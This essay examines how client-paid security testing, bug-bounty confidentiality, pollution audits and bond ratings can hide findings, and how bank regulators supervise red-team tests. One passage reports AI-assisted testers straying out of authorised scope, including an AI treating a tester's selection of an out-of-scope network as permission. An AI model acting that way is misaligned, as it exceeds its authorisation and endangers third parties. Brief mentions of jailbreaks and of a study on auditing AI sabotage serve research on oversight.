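A client who buys only one test cannot measure the overlap between testers' findings. Comparing the results with next year's test doesn't help much if the client has repaired the flaws in the meantime. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes leaving one team's findings unfixed to see whether a second team finds them, which would be risky on a live system. It also describes planting flaws and counting how many the testers find. This gives a direct estimate of *s*, the chance of finding an in-scope flaw, but only for flaws that resemble the planted ones.

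### Whether certificates identify good testers

Lin and colleagues listed the certificates held by the ten professionals in their study. All ten had at least one, so a client who hired only certified testers would not have excluded any of them. Five held the OSCP, a penetration-testing certificate that employers often ask for. The table ranks the ten by total score, which combines the difficulty and severity of their findings.

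| Rank among the ten | Certificates | Holds OSCP | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Yes | 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | 5 | No | 8 | 90.0 |
| 3 | 7 | No | 13 | 85.8 |
| 4 | 3 | Yes | 7 | 68.4 |
| 5 | 1 | Yes | 7 | 65.0 |
| 6 | 1 | No | 4 | 53.0 |
| 7 | 2 | No | 5 | 48.0 |
| 8 | 1 | No | 6 | 39.0 |
| 9 | 1 | Yes | 3 | 26.4 |
| 10 | 2 | Yes | 3 | 25.4 |

The five OSCP holders included both the highest and lowest scorers, and they averaged 59, slightly below the other five testers' 63. The certificate would therefore have been almost useless to a client for predicting a tester's score. The number of certificates was a better guide, since the four testers with three or more took the top four places. This may only be because experienced or enthusiastic people collect certificates, and with ten testers it could be luck.

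Lin and colleagues defend certificates by citing surveys of salaries and hiring preferences. Those surveys show that employers pay more for testers with certificates, but employers may be no better at judging testers than the clients who struggled to tell bidders apart.

Among the freelancers, only the two who claimed an OSCP found a flaw. Those who mentioned a Certified Ethical Hacker qualification found nothing. Nobody checked these claims. A certificate may well screen out the worst testers, since all ten of Lin and colleagues' testers found at least one critical flaw, but their scores still varied fourfold. None of the ten listed a CREST qualification, so their results are only indirect evidence about the titles that British schemes require.

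### What AI testers do to the spread

AI assistance helps weak testers most. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, 20 testers used Claude Code, a coding agent, running a DeepSeek model, and each was paired with an unaided tester. The assisted testers had a median of 14 findings, compared with 2 for the unaided testers, and 13 of them reached the internal machines, compared with 3 unaided testers. The assisted tester scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. But the highest score, 158, went to an unaided tester, and the best assisted score was 135.

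The assisted testers also tended to attack in the same way. Twelve of the 13 who reached the internal machines got in through the same web application. Two of the three successful unaided testers instead went through a network gateway, a route that no assisted tester managed to use. The unaided group also made 16 findings that the assisted group missed, 11 of them high or critical. The assisted group's coverage was therefore less thorough than 13 successful break-ins would suggest. If the client had already fixed that web application, the assisted group might have done much worse, though nobody tested this.

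Different models can also miss the same flaws. Yang and colleagues tested eight models from five companies, and all eight missed the same 23 flaws. If their misses had been independent, the expected number of flaws missed by all eight would have been below one. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was shared training data, unusually hard flaws or errors by the grader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which was also one of the eight.

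The flaws an AI tester misses depend on the model, but also vary between runs and with the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) reports that repeated runs of one AI tester substantially increased the share of flaws found, even though the runs shared no memory. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 in a security harness found 31 flaws that it missed in ordinary review, but missed 11 that it had found in ordinary review. Running the same model again, or in a different harness, is therefore useful, but the results are not independent assessments.

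Human testers also share blind spots. In the university study, no professional broke into one old Dell management server, because modern browsers would not load its login page. Lin and colleagues' AI agent, ARTEMIS, got in from the command line. But ARTEMIS could not use a graphical interface, so it missed a way to take over Windows machines that eight of the ten professionals found. It ran on 2025 models, and newer agents may have overcome this weakness.

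Using AI in testing has drawbacks that a client should weigh against the extra findings. In Yu and colleagues' study, expert reviewers rejected about a quarter of the findings from AI-assisted testers and 19% of those from unaided testers. Fifteen of the 20 assisted testers also went outside the authorised scope, as did two of the unaided testers. In one case the AI proposed an out-of-scope network, the tester selected that option, and the AI treated the selection as permission.

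For a client who can afford two tests, the evidence favours two different kinds over two of the same kind. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) presents a benchmark from Snyk, which sells a rule-based source-code scanner. The scanner and a single AI review together found 101 of 108 known flaws, as many as all seven comparable set-ups combined. Snyk has an interest in showing that AI customers still need its scanner, but Elder and colleagues, who had no such product to sell, also found that each technique caught flaws the others missed.

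## Findings kept out of sight in penetration tests and bug bounties

A client that hires two testers can choose which report to show, ask for changes to either, or show neither. A finding can be hidden or played down in four ways: the tester leaves it out of the report, the client gets its severity lowered in the draft, the whole report stays confidential, or the client publishes only its best result. The first two can mislead even a customer who reads the full report. All four lower *r*, the chance that a finding reaches the reader.

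### Findings left out or marked down

TrustedSec, an American testing firm, is unusually open about omitting findings. Sullivan (2025), in *Why is this Finding on my Pentest Report?*, invites clients to say at the kickoff call which known issues they want left out, moved to an appendix or marked "Informational". The firm "routinely" tailors its reports this way.

Sullivan presents this as good service, and to some extent it is. The findings that clients dispute are mostly minor, such as missing security headers or outdated JavaScript libraries. A client who already knows about them learns nothing from seeing them, but a customer who receives the same report does not know about them. Minor findings can also lead to serious ones. Clients often object to findings about verbose error messages, yet Sullivan recalls a consultant who got an encryption key from such a message, used it to decrypt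 the application's responses and found flaws that exposed sensitive information.

Include Security's *Misinterpreted* (2025) describes pressure from clients and opens with a typical complaint: "I can't show this to my customers! I need a clean report!" The firm tells such clients that they need not fix everything. If a client decides not to fix a flaw, Include Security prints the client's reasons in its follow-up report on repairs. This seems much better than deleting the finding, because the client's customers can read the reasons and decide whether to believe them.

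This evidence is anecdotal. Both firms sell tests, and neither gives a figure for how often clients ask for changes or how often it agrees to them. Neither describes leaving a critical flaw out of a report. Testers also have a reason to report too much, because, according to Sullivan, no consultant wants to hand over a report with no findings.

### Confidential reports and lawsuits

A penetration test report normally goes to the client, who decides who else may see it. According to *Remediate Penetration Test Findings*, a guide from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, clients increasingly commission tests through outside lawyers to protect the report from disclosure, though the guide gives no figures. Clients probably do this because a report listing a serious flaw they never repaired would help anyone suing them after a breach.

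Clients sometimes sue the assessor. In December 2015 the casino operator Affinity Gaming sued the security firm Trustwave in Nevada. Trustwave had investigated a theft of customers' card data in 2013 and, according to the complaint, told Affinity that the breach was "contained". PropertyCasualty360 (2016) reports that Affinity later learned the breach was continuing and hired a second firm, Mandiant. According to the complaint, Mandiant concluded that Trustwave's statements were untrue and its work "woefully inadequate". Trustwave disputed the allegations.

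Affinity's case against Trustwave is informative about an assessor's duties, although it concerned an investigation after a breach rather than a penetration test, and the complaint gives only one side's account. A legal comment on the BreachExchange mailing list pointed out that Affinity barely relied on its contract with Trustwave, which probably contained disclaimers and limits on liability. If so, even the paying client had weak rights under the contract. The casino guests whose card numbers were stolen were not Trustwave's clients.

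Lawsuits like Affinity's also do little about suppressed findings. A client may sue an assessor for missing something the client wanted to know, and that risk gives assessors a reason to look harder, which may raise *s*. But a client has no reason to sue a tester for leaving out a finding at the client's own request. Outsiders learned what Trustwave had told Affinity only because the two companies fell out.

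### Non-disclosure terms in bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders for each flaw they report. Companies such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd run these programmes for clients and publish their terms, so confidentiality is better documented in bug bounties than in ordinary penetration testing.

In the 1990s, some researchers wanted to publish every flaw immediately because they thought companies would not otherwise fix them. Companies replied that publication helped attackers. The compromise was coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the company privately, waits while it works on a repair, and then publishes. Albert, a technology lawyer, describes this compromise in a 2025 conference talk, *Everything Old Is New Again*, and argues that bounty platforms undermine it when they make researchers agree to confidentiality that may never end. Schneier (2025) agrees in *Legal Restrictions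 on Vulnerability Disclosure*, and repeats his 2007 remark that the compromise works only while full disclosure remains a threat.

binreaper's *The Disclosure Gap* (2026), by a pseudonymous researcher who takes part in bounties, compares platforms' terms with the deadlines of three organisations that handle flaws independently. These are CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University; Google's Project Zero; and ZDI, which buys flaws from researchers. The table combines that comparison with the current rules in HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* and Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*.

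| Who handles the report | Whose consent publication needs | Time limit on silence |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Nobody's | 45 days |
| Project Zero | Nobody's | 90 days if unrepaired, otherwise 30 days after the repair |
| ZDI | Nobody's | 120 days, with some grace periods |
| HackerOne, default setting | The client can object | 30 days if nobody objects and the client has resolved the flaw |
| HackerOne, private programme | Non-disclosure by default | None by default |
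| Bugcrowd | The client's | None |
| Intigriti | The client's and Intigriti's | None |
| Zerocopter | No procedure for publishing | Five years after the agreement ends |
| YesWeHack | No procedure for publishing | None |

HackerOne has recently narrowed its one general exception allowing researchers to publish without a client's agreement. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Guidelines* of 2019, a researcher could publish as a last resort if 180 days had passed and the client was "unable or unwilling" to give a timeline for disclosure. Since 27 July 2026, a researcher may do so only if the client has left a formal request unanswered for 180 days despite regular reminders, and only if the client's own policy does not forbid it. A client can therefore block publication by refusing the request. The older right was also limited, because a client's policy overrode the guidelines wherever the two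 conflicted.

Bugcrowd's rules also cover submissions that the client rejects as invalid or out of scope, so a client can decide that a report describes no real flaw and still forbid the researcher from sharing it. Researchers who want to keep the right to publish an out-of-scope flaw must report it directly to the client, outside the platform.

AI companies' disclosure policies often exclude the failures that red teamers look for. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, were among the problems that vendors most often declared out of scope. A researcher who submits one through Bugcrowd anyway may get neither a bounty nor permission to publish.

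### What researchers object to and how platforms reply

The best-known cases come from a 2020 investigation by CSO, a trade magazine for security managers. Jonathan Leitschuh found a flaw in Zoom that affected millions of Mac users. Zoom offered him a bounty through Bugcrowd on condition that he sign a non-disclosure agreement. He refused, gave Zoom 90 days to fix the flaw, and published it when Zoom had still not released a patch. Zoom then fixed it. Kevin Finisterre turned down $30,000 from DJI, a drone maker, because it demanded that he keep quiet about a data breach.

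Both men are known because they refused the money. A researcher who took it could not have told CSO, so the cases show that companies have tried to buy silence, but not how often they succeed or how many of the hidden flaws they quietly fixed. Uber's conduct was worse. The Parallax's *What's in a bug bounty?* describes how the company tried to disguise an extortion payment as a bounty.

Researchers also complain about how clients rate the severity of flaws. In a bug bounty the client usually sets this rating, which affects how much it pays. John Jackson, who founded a hacking group, told TechTarget in *Bug bounty programs in 2021* that some programmes underpaid researchers or lowered the severity of bugs. He may be right, but researchers also have a financial reason to rate their bugs highly.

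Alex Rice, HackerOne's co-founder, defended private programmes to CSO. He said some organisations have legal or regulatory worries about inviting reports from everyone, and starting privately with a few researchers helps them get used to it. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program Best Practices* cites a survey in which half of the hackers said they had at some point chosen not to disclose a flaw. Of those, 27% blamed the lack of any channel for reporting it. A confidential report is better than the company never hearing of the flaw.

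The platforms do not require secrecy everywhere. Bugcrowd recommends coordinated disclosure by default for new public programmes and strongly recommends it for continuing private ones, though clients may decline. Its default for on-demand bounties and one of its penetration-testing services is non-disclosure. HackerOne's private clients can opt to share reports, but only other invited hackers will see them, according to HackerOne's *Hacktivity Disclosure for Private Programs*. Testers can therefore learn from each other's work, but customers learn nothing from these reports.

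HackerOne stresses that joining a private programme is optional, but this is a weaker defence when the programme is the only authorised way to report a flaw. CSO found that PayPal directed everyone reporting a flaw to its HackerOne programme, which required non-disclosure, and denied safe harbour to anyone who reported another way. PayPal did not respond to CSO.

Katie Moussouris, formerly HackerOne's chief policy officer, called the platforms' business a "perversion" of disclosure. She said she was speaking against her own interest, since she would profit if HackerOne went public, but she also ran a consultancy that advises companies on bounties. Palant (2018), in *If your bug bounty program is private, why do you have it?*, objects more mildly that a private bounty is really a penetration test. That seems right. Rice's defence supports private programmes as a way to get flaws repaired,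 but not as a source of reassurance. Bugcrowd told CSO that 90% of its bounties were private, or invitation-only.

### Publishing only the best result

A client can also mislead readers without asking any tester to change a report. It can commission several tests, publish a clean report if it gets one, and keep the others confidential. Each additional test raises the chance that at least one report will be clean. The concern rests on this probability rather than on documented cases, since outsiders would rarely see the reports that could expose the practice.

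Suppose a test catches a serious flaw 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A flawed system then passes one test with probability 0.4. If the client orders three independent tests and repairs nothing in between, all three catch the flaw with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. The client therefore gets at least one clean report with probability 1 − 0.216 = 0.784. In general, with *n* tests that each have detection probability *d*, the chance is

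1 − dⁿ

A sound system always passes. If half of all systems are flawed, a clean report from a single test this good leaves a 29% chance of a flaw, as the table in the first section showed. If the client chose a clean report from three, the chance is 44% (0.784 / (0.784 + 1)). The last column of the table shows what the reader could conclude if the client published every report and all were clean.

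| Tests ordered | Flawed system gets at least one clean report | Flaw remains, if the client publishes one clean report | Flaw remains, if all reports are public and clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 64% | 39% | 14% |
| 3 | 78% | 44% | 6% |
| 5 | 92% | 48% | 1% |

The same three tests can leave a 6% or a 44% chance of a flaw, depending on whether the reader sees every result or only a selected pass. Running more tests makes full publication more convincing but selective publication less convincing. With enough hidden tests, a published pass is almost worthless as evidence, because almost any flawed system will eventually pass one.

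Better testers make it harder for a client to hide a flaw by picking the clean report from several tests, but they don't prevent it. If each test catches the flaw 90% of the time, the chance that a flaw remains despite a clean report is 9% after one test and 21% when the client picked from three. With the weaker testers, this is also fairly cheap, since a client with a flawed system who stops at the first clean report, or after three tests, pays for about two tests on average.

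Testers often share blind spots, which changes the result. If all three would miss exactly the same flaws, the second and third tests don't raise the client's chance of getting a clean report, which stays at 29%. Real tests probably fall somewhere between that and full independence. A client who repairs the flaw after a bad report and then publishes a clean retest is doing something quite different and useful, although readers should still want to see the first report.

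### Why readers cannot rely on silence

One reply is that readers should treat an unpublished report as a bad one. A client with a clean report gains by publishing it, so readers can assume that a client who publishes nothing got a worse one. A client with only minor findings then gains by publishing too, because otherwise readers will suspect major ones. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the clients with the worst reports stay silent.

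Readers can infer a flaw from a developer's silence if they know who took a test. Suppose 1,000 developers, half of them with a seriously flawed system, each take one test that catches 60% of such flaws. Developers publish all the clean reports, so every silent developer has a flawed system. Now suppose that only 200 took the test and readers don't know which. Sixty of these get a bad report and stay silent. The 800 who took no test are also silent, and 400 of them have flawed systems. Of the 860 silent developers, 460 have a flawed system, so silence raises a reader's estimate only from 50% to 53%.

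Selective publication is even harder to spot than silence, because the client has published a clean report and readers would need to know that other tests took place. Bounty terms can hide those tests. Bugcrowd forbids researchers to tell outsiders that a private programme even exists. The client may announce the programme, but has little reason to if it dislikes the results.

### Confidentiality with a deadline

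There is a good case for keeping a new finding secret. If a researcher publishes a working attack before a fix exists, attackers can use it on people who cannot protect themselves. Even after that, users need time to install the fix. None of the independent organisations in the comparison above publishes every flaw on the day it receives the report.

This argument justifies delaying disclosure, but not withholding it permanently. Other people may find and exploit the same flaw even if customers are not told about it. For this reason, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the American cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the NSA and agencies from Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, warns that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk. It tells software suppliers to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements and to set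 time frames for repair and disclosure that they can adjust with the researcher. The guidance is not binding. HackerOne narrowed its 180-day exception twelve days after the guidance came out.

A disclosure deadline also removes most of the benefit of selective publication. Suppose a client commissions three tests and publishes only the one clean report. If testers may publish their findings after 90 days, the flaws found in the other two tests will become public soon afterwards.

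Fixed disclosure deadlines have their own problems, especially now that AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reports that Anthropic's Glasswing programme had found 6,202 high- or critical-severity flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its disclosures because they needed more time to write patches. That is a reason to extend a deadline for people who are working on a repair, but not to let a company close a report and keep it secret for good.

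Disclosure deadlines suit software products better than a client's own network. Users of a product need to know about a flaw so that they can install the patch. But nobody outside a council needs the details of a weak password on one of its servers, and a full report might help an attacker for years. For tests of its own network, the client could publish the date, the scope, and the number and severity of the findings, without the instructions for exploiting them. If the client does this for every test, a customer needs little more to judge a clean report.

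## Who pays the auditor in Gujarat and in bond ratings

Tests would probably reveal more if someone other than the client chose and paid the tester, but penetration testing researchers have not measured how much more. Economists have studied the effect of who pays in two other industries where companies pay to be assessed: pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat and corporate bond rating.

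### Pollution audits in Gujarat

According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), farmers went to court in 1995 because the state of Gujarat had not stopped factories from dumping effluent into an irrigation canal. The High Court then ordered polluting plants to have yearly environmental audits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution on three visits a year. The auditor sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which could close the plant or have its electricity cut off.

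The system had strict formal safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper sampling and laboratory work for a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues infer in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

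With the board's help, the researchers ran an experiment on 473 plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. For the audits of 2009 and 2010, 240 plants kept the usual system and 233, picked at random, moved to a new one. Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom they paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

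Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The legal limit for suspended particles in chimney smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the limit and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. If plants had really been aiming just under the limit, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too, so auditors seem to have invented many of the numbers. They even overstated the pollution of some very clean plants, presumably because writing down a number just below the limit was cheaper than measuring.

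The table covers all the pollutants and follows from the study's estimates.

| System | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | According to repeat checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant hires and pays the auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Random assignment, central payment and repeat checks | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. If every violation that auditors reported was real, auditors hired by the plants reported about 35% of all violations, and auditors under the new system reported about 86%. When an auditor reported a reading as within the limit, it was really above the limit 34% of the time under the usual system and 8% under the new one.

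In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported more violations at plants assigned to it than at plants that had hired it, which means the new system did not simply attract more honest firms. Its staff presumably had the same skills at both groups of plants, so the difference came from how the firm got the work, what it was paid and whether anyone checked its work.

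Plants also polluted less once the audits improved. About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' research network, gives the fall as 28%. The fall was mainly in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the board's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The size of the fall is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants under the usual system account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

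### Which changes made the difference

The 80% reflects several changes, so it should not be quoted as the effect of who pays. The new system introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment, much higher fees and repeat checks together, and added pay for accuracy later. The sample was too small to test each change separately.

Auditors under the new system reported more pollution from the first season, before they were paid a bonus for accuracy, so the bonus cannot explain the whole effect. Their readings rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, which suggests that it helped too, though something else may have changed at the start of the second year. Auditors under the usual system became more accurate after a recent repeat check, which is tentative evidence that checks also matter.

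The changes probably depend on each other. If nobody checks the work, a better-paid auditor can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, those known for leniency will keep getting work even when someone checks a few readings. And if the fee does not cover the cost of the measurements, auditors will be tempted to skip some of them, whoever pays.

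Gujarat adopted only part of the package. In 2015 the board began assigning auditors at random and setting their fees, but 3ie found that by 2019 it had still not introduced repeat on-site checks. A former official said the board had taken up only the few suggestions that were "practicable". There is little evidence on how well this reduced version works. In *Other important issues*, part of a 2022 report, India's state auditor, the CAG, examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019 and found that their air readings did not match the board's own. It did not give the size or direction of the mismatch, and readings taken honestly on different days can differ.

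India's national rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) also require random assignment, but they leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits assigned by a project's proponent.

### Bond ratings before and after 1974

A bond rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay, and a better grade usually means a lower interest rate. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read their ratings. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies that borrow the money, in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974.

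Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The method subtracts the earlier gap from the later one:

shift = (S&P − Moody's, after July 1974) − (S&P − Moody's, before)

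Moody's charged issuers throughout the study period, which covered bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. A change in the economy that made all bonds look safer should therefore have raised both agencies' ratings without changing the gap between them.

In a summary published a year earlier, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. This lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving the borrower $51,000 a year in 1974 money. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. Leniency towards the clients with the most at stake would explain that pattern more easily than a general change in S&P's methods. But the switch was not random, and S&P may have changed something else in 1974 that affected those bonds in particular.

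Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that contracts with issuers gave the agencies more private information. He found that issuer-paid agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default after the switch, and that their more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits. These findings may be compatible with inflated ratings, since an agency that learns more about its clients could get better at telling sound borrowers from weak ones and still rate the weak ones a little too highly. Red-teaming firms face the same trade-off between access to a client's information and independence from the client.

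Charging the readers instead can introduce a different bias. In a draft paper, *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want those yields but must hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings, so they benefit from generous ratings too. Similarly, a company that has already decided to buy an AI model may not want to pay for a test that finds serious flaws in it.

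### When a reputation keeps testers honest

A common defence of client-paid testing is that testers need a reputation for honesty, because a clean report from a tester known to be lenient is worth little to the client. Suppose a tester gains *G* by going easy on a client, outsiders discover this with probability *e*, and discovery costs the tester *L* in future profits. Leniency does not pay as long as

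e × L > G

If leniency brings a tester £20,000 of repeat business and exposure would cost it £500,000, leniency loses money on average once outsiders catch more than 4% of lenient reports. But the loss from exposure is large only if clients want a tester whom outsiders trust. If they just want a certificate and any approved firm can issue one, a reputation for leniency may bring in work.

The reputation argument fits bond ratings fairly well, because investors eventually learn which borrowers default and could compare S&P's rating with Moody's from the start. This may be why S&P's ratings rose by only a fraction of a category, and not at all for bonds where it had less to gain from leniency.

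In Gujarat, reputation did much less to keep auditors accurate. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, measured the accuracy of 17 auditors at plants that had hired them. Fifteen reported too little pollution on average, and the worst was off by 1.5 standard deviations. For one common measure of organic pollution in water, a fifth of that gap, or 0.3 standard deviations, was about twice the legal limit. The head of the board said it knew which auditors were good and which were bad, so auditors did have reputations, but most plants had little use for a strict auditor.

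Some accurate auditors still found clients, and they seem to have earned more than other auditors. Hiring an auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy, rather than the 25th, was associated with about 22% fewer costly penalties for the plant. Duflo and colleagues think that cleaner plants hired accurate auditors to show the board they had little to hide, while dirtier plants chose lenient ones. With only 17 auditors, these estimates are imprecise, and the difference in audit fees could easily be due to chance.

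If red teaming works the same way, a clean report from a firm known to be strict is worth more than one from an unknown firm, partly because developers with weak models will avoid the strict firm. But readers need a way to learn which firms are strict. A later breach is only weak evidence that a tester was lax, since honest testers miss flaws too.

### Checking a search that found nothing

Someone else can remeasure pollution at the same outlet. This check is imperfect because pollution varies from day to day, but it was good enough to expose the auditors in Gujarat. A clean red-team report is harder to check because it records a search that found nothing. If a second team finds a serious flaw, the first team may have been careless, dishonest or just unlucky, since even good testers often miss what others find. If the second team also finds nothing, both may have missed the same flaw.

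Planted flaws are easier to interpret, and economic theory supports the idea. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Rahman proposing a contract in which an employer changes something at random and checks whether the inspector reports it. They considered repeat measurements a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution already varies somewhat at random.

A few planted flaws are not enough to judge a tester fairly. Suppose a careful tester has a 50% chance of finding each flaw and a careless tester has a 20% chance, independently of the others. With ten planted flaws, a rule that fails anyone who finds three or fewer will catch 88% of careless testers but fail 17% of careful ones. With 40 flaws spread over several engagements, a rule that fails anyone who finds 14 or fewer will catch 99% of careless testers and fail only 4% of careful ones. A body that oversees many tests could collect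 this much evidence about a firm, but a client who buys one test a year could not.

AI researchers have already used tests with known answers to measure auditors. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) covers 104 audits by 25 people. The researchers did not pay auditors for successful detection or compare payment schemes, so the study cannot show how incentives would change the results.

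It also matters who plants the flaws. A client who wants a clean report could tell the tester where the planted flaws are, or ask the tester to keep them in the report and remove the real findings. An outsider would have to plant flaws without the client's knowledge, which would be risky on a live network. Doing this with an AI model would be harder still, because the developer's own engineers would probably have to train the flaw into a copy.

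Outsiders can check whether a tester did the work and reported what it found more easily than they can judge the quality of its search. They could compare the tester's logs with the final report to see whether it left out any findings. They could also check whether a tester who promised 10,000 attempts at an attack had made only 500. These checks would not prove that the search was good, but they would catch a tester that reported tests it never ran, much as a pollution auditor might report a reading that nobody took.

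Paying for accuracy is harder to apply to red teaming. Auditors in Gujarat earned more if their readings matched the repeat checks, but red teamers have no such number to match. A bonus for each flaw found would encourage them to report trivial flaws and false alarms, and limiting the bonus to planted flaws would encourage them to look for flaws that seem planted.

Random assignment and central payment do not depend on repeatable measurements, and *Outsider Oversight* suggested similar arrangements for AI audits in 2022. These arrangements should make testers less afraid to report what they find, but a tester with a flat fee and no checks has little reason to search hard. The Gujarat experiment did not test that case, because every auditor in the new system knew that someone might repeat their readings. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that evidence on alternatives to payment by the audited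 company is limited. Testers also need time to learn a complicated system. Where this costs a lot, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than one year.

The experiment provides no evidence about scope either, because Gujarat's rules fixed the list of pollutants and a plant could not ask its auditor to leave out the worst one. Even if a tester is randomly assigned and centrally paid, an AI developer could still keep its weakest product out of the test unless whoever assigns the tester also sets the scope.

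## Regulator-supervised testing of banks

Financial regulators have tried letting banks choose and pay the tester while the regulators help set the scope and see the findings, which is almost the reverse of the Gujarat experiment. The Bank of England has used such a scheme, CBEST, since 2014. The original plan covered 20 institutions, according to ITPro's *Bank of England to simulate cyber attacks to test threat response*. In 2024 the British regulators added STAR-FS, a version for firms whose failure would not endanger the financial system.

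TIBER-EU is a European framework for the same kind of test, which the EU calls threat-led penetration testing. Testers imitate the attackers most likely to target a particular bank and attack its live systems while nearly all its staff are unaware of the test. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes these tests compulsory for the most important financial firms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. These mirror TIBER-EU's method, so a bank can follow TIBER-EU wherever it is consistent with DORA.

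### One CBEST test from letter to repairs

A CBEST test usually starts with a letter from the regulator and takes nine to twelve months. Under the Bank of England's guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the bank being tested forms a small control group, whose members are the only employees who know about the test. The regulator must approve any change to the group.

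The regulator then chooses services whose disruption could harm customers, the bank or the wider financial system. It might choose the service that sends customers' payments. The bank proposes which of its systems support that service and explains its choice. The regulator and the bank then agree on what the testers should try to do to each system, such as steal data, alter it or stop the system from working.

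The bank hires accredited suppliers for threat intelligence and testing, and one company can provide both. The regulator supplies contract clauses that require the bank to hand over drafts as well as final documents on request. If the bank got a finding softened between drafts, the regulator could therefore discover the change by comparing the two versions.

The intelligence supplier spends about ten weeks working out who might attack the bank and what they could learn about it from outside. It then writes the attack scenarios, which might include a criminal group breaking in through a software vendor. The testers turn the scenarios into a plan, and everyone discusses the scenarios and the plan at a three-hour workshop with the regulator. The scenarios are final only once they reflect the regulator's comments.

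The testing phase takes about 14 weeks, and the regulator usually gets weekly updates. If the testers get stuck, the bank can give them a "leg-up", such as access to its internal network, so they can try the next stage. The regulator must agree to the leg-up, and it must appear in the report. Most of the unaided testers in Yu and colleagues' experiment got no result on the internal machines, but a CBEST team in that position could start again from inside the network.

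The testers normally deliver a draft report within two weeks of finishing. The bank removes staff names, server names and similar details before passing it to the regulator. The bank can raise what it thinks are mistakes with the regulator at a review workshop, which the testers also attend. At the workshop, the testers explain how far they got in each scenario and what they might have achieved with more time, which readers need to know to interpret a clean report.

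Finally, the bank writes a repair plan but does not receive a pass or fail grade. The regulator comments on the plan and then tracks the repairs, often for six to twelve months or longer.

### How STAR-FS and DORA divide control

The other two schemes follow similar steps but give the regulator different amounts of control.

| | CBEST | STAR-FS | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the services to test | Regulator | Firm, with its testers | Firm |
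| Regulator's part in the scope | Agrees it with the bank | Can comment if the test is to count for supervision | Must approve it |
| Who writes the scenarios | Outside intelligence supplier | Outside intelligence supplier | Outside intelligence supplier; the firm selects at least three |
| Who hires and pays the testers | Bank | Firm | Firm |
| What the regulator receives | Test report without sensitive details, and repair plan | Summary and repair plan | Test report, summary and repair plan |

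Under DORA, the bank must list all its critical functions and explain why it left any out of the test. Its board approves this document and sends it to the authority for approval. A bank that wanted to leave out its payments function would have to defend that choice in writing, whereas clients of CHECK tests accused each other of quietly narrowing the scope. The authority also approves the intelligence report and the attack plan. The attack must last at least 12 weeks, and the testers report to the authority every week.

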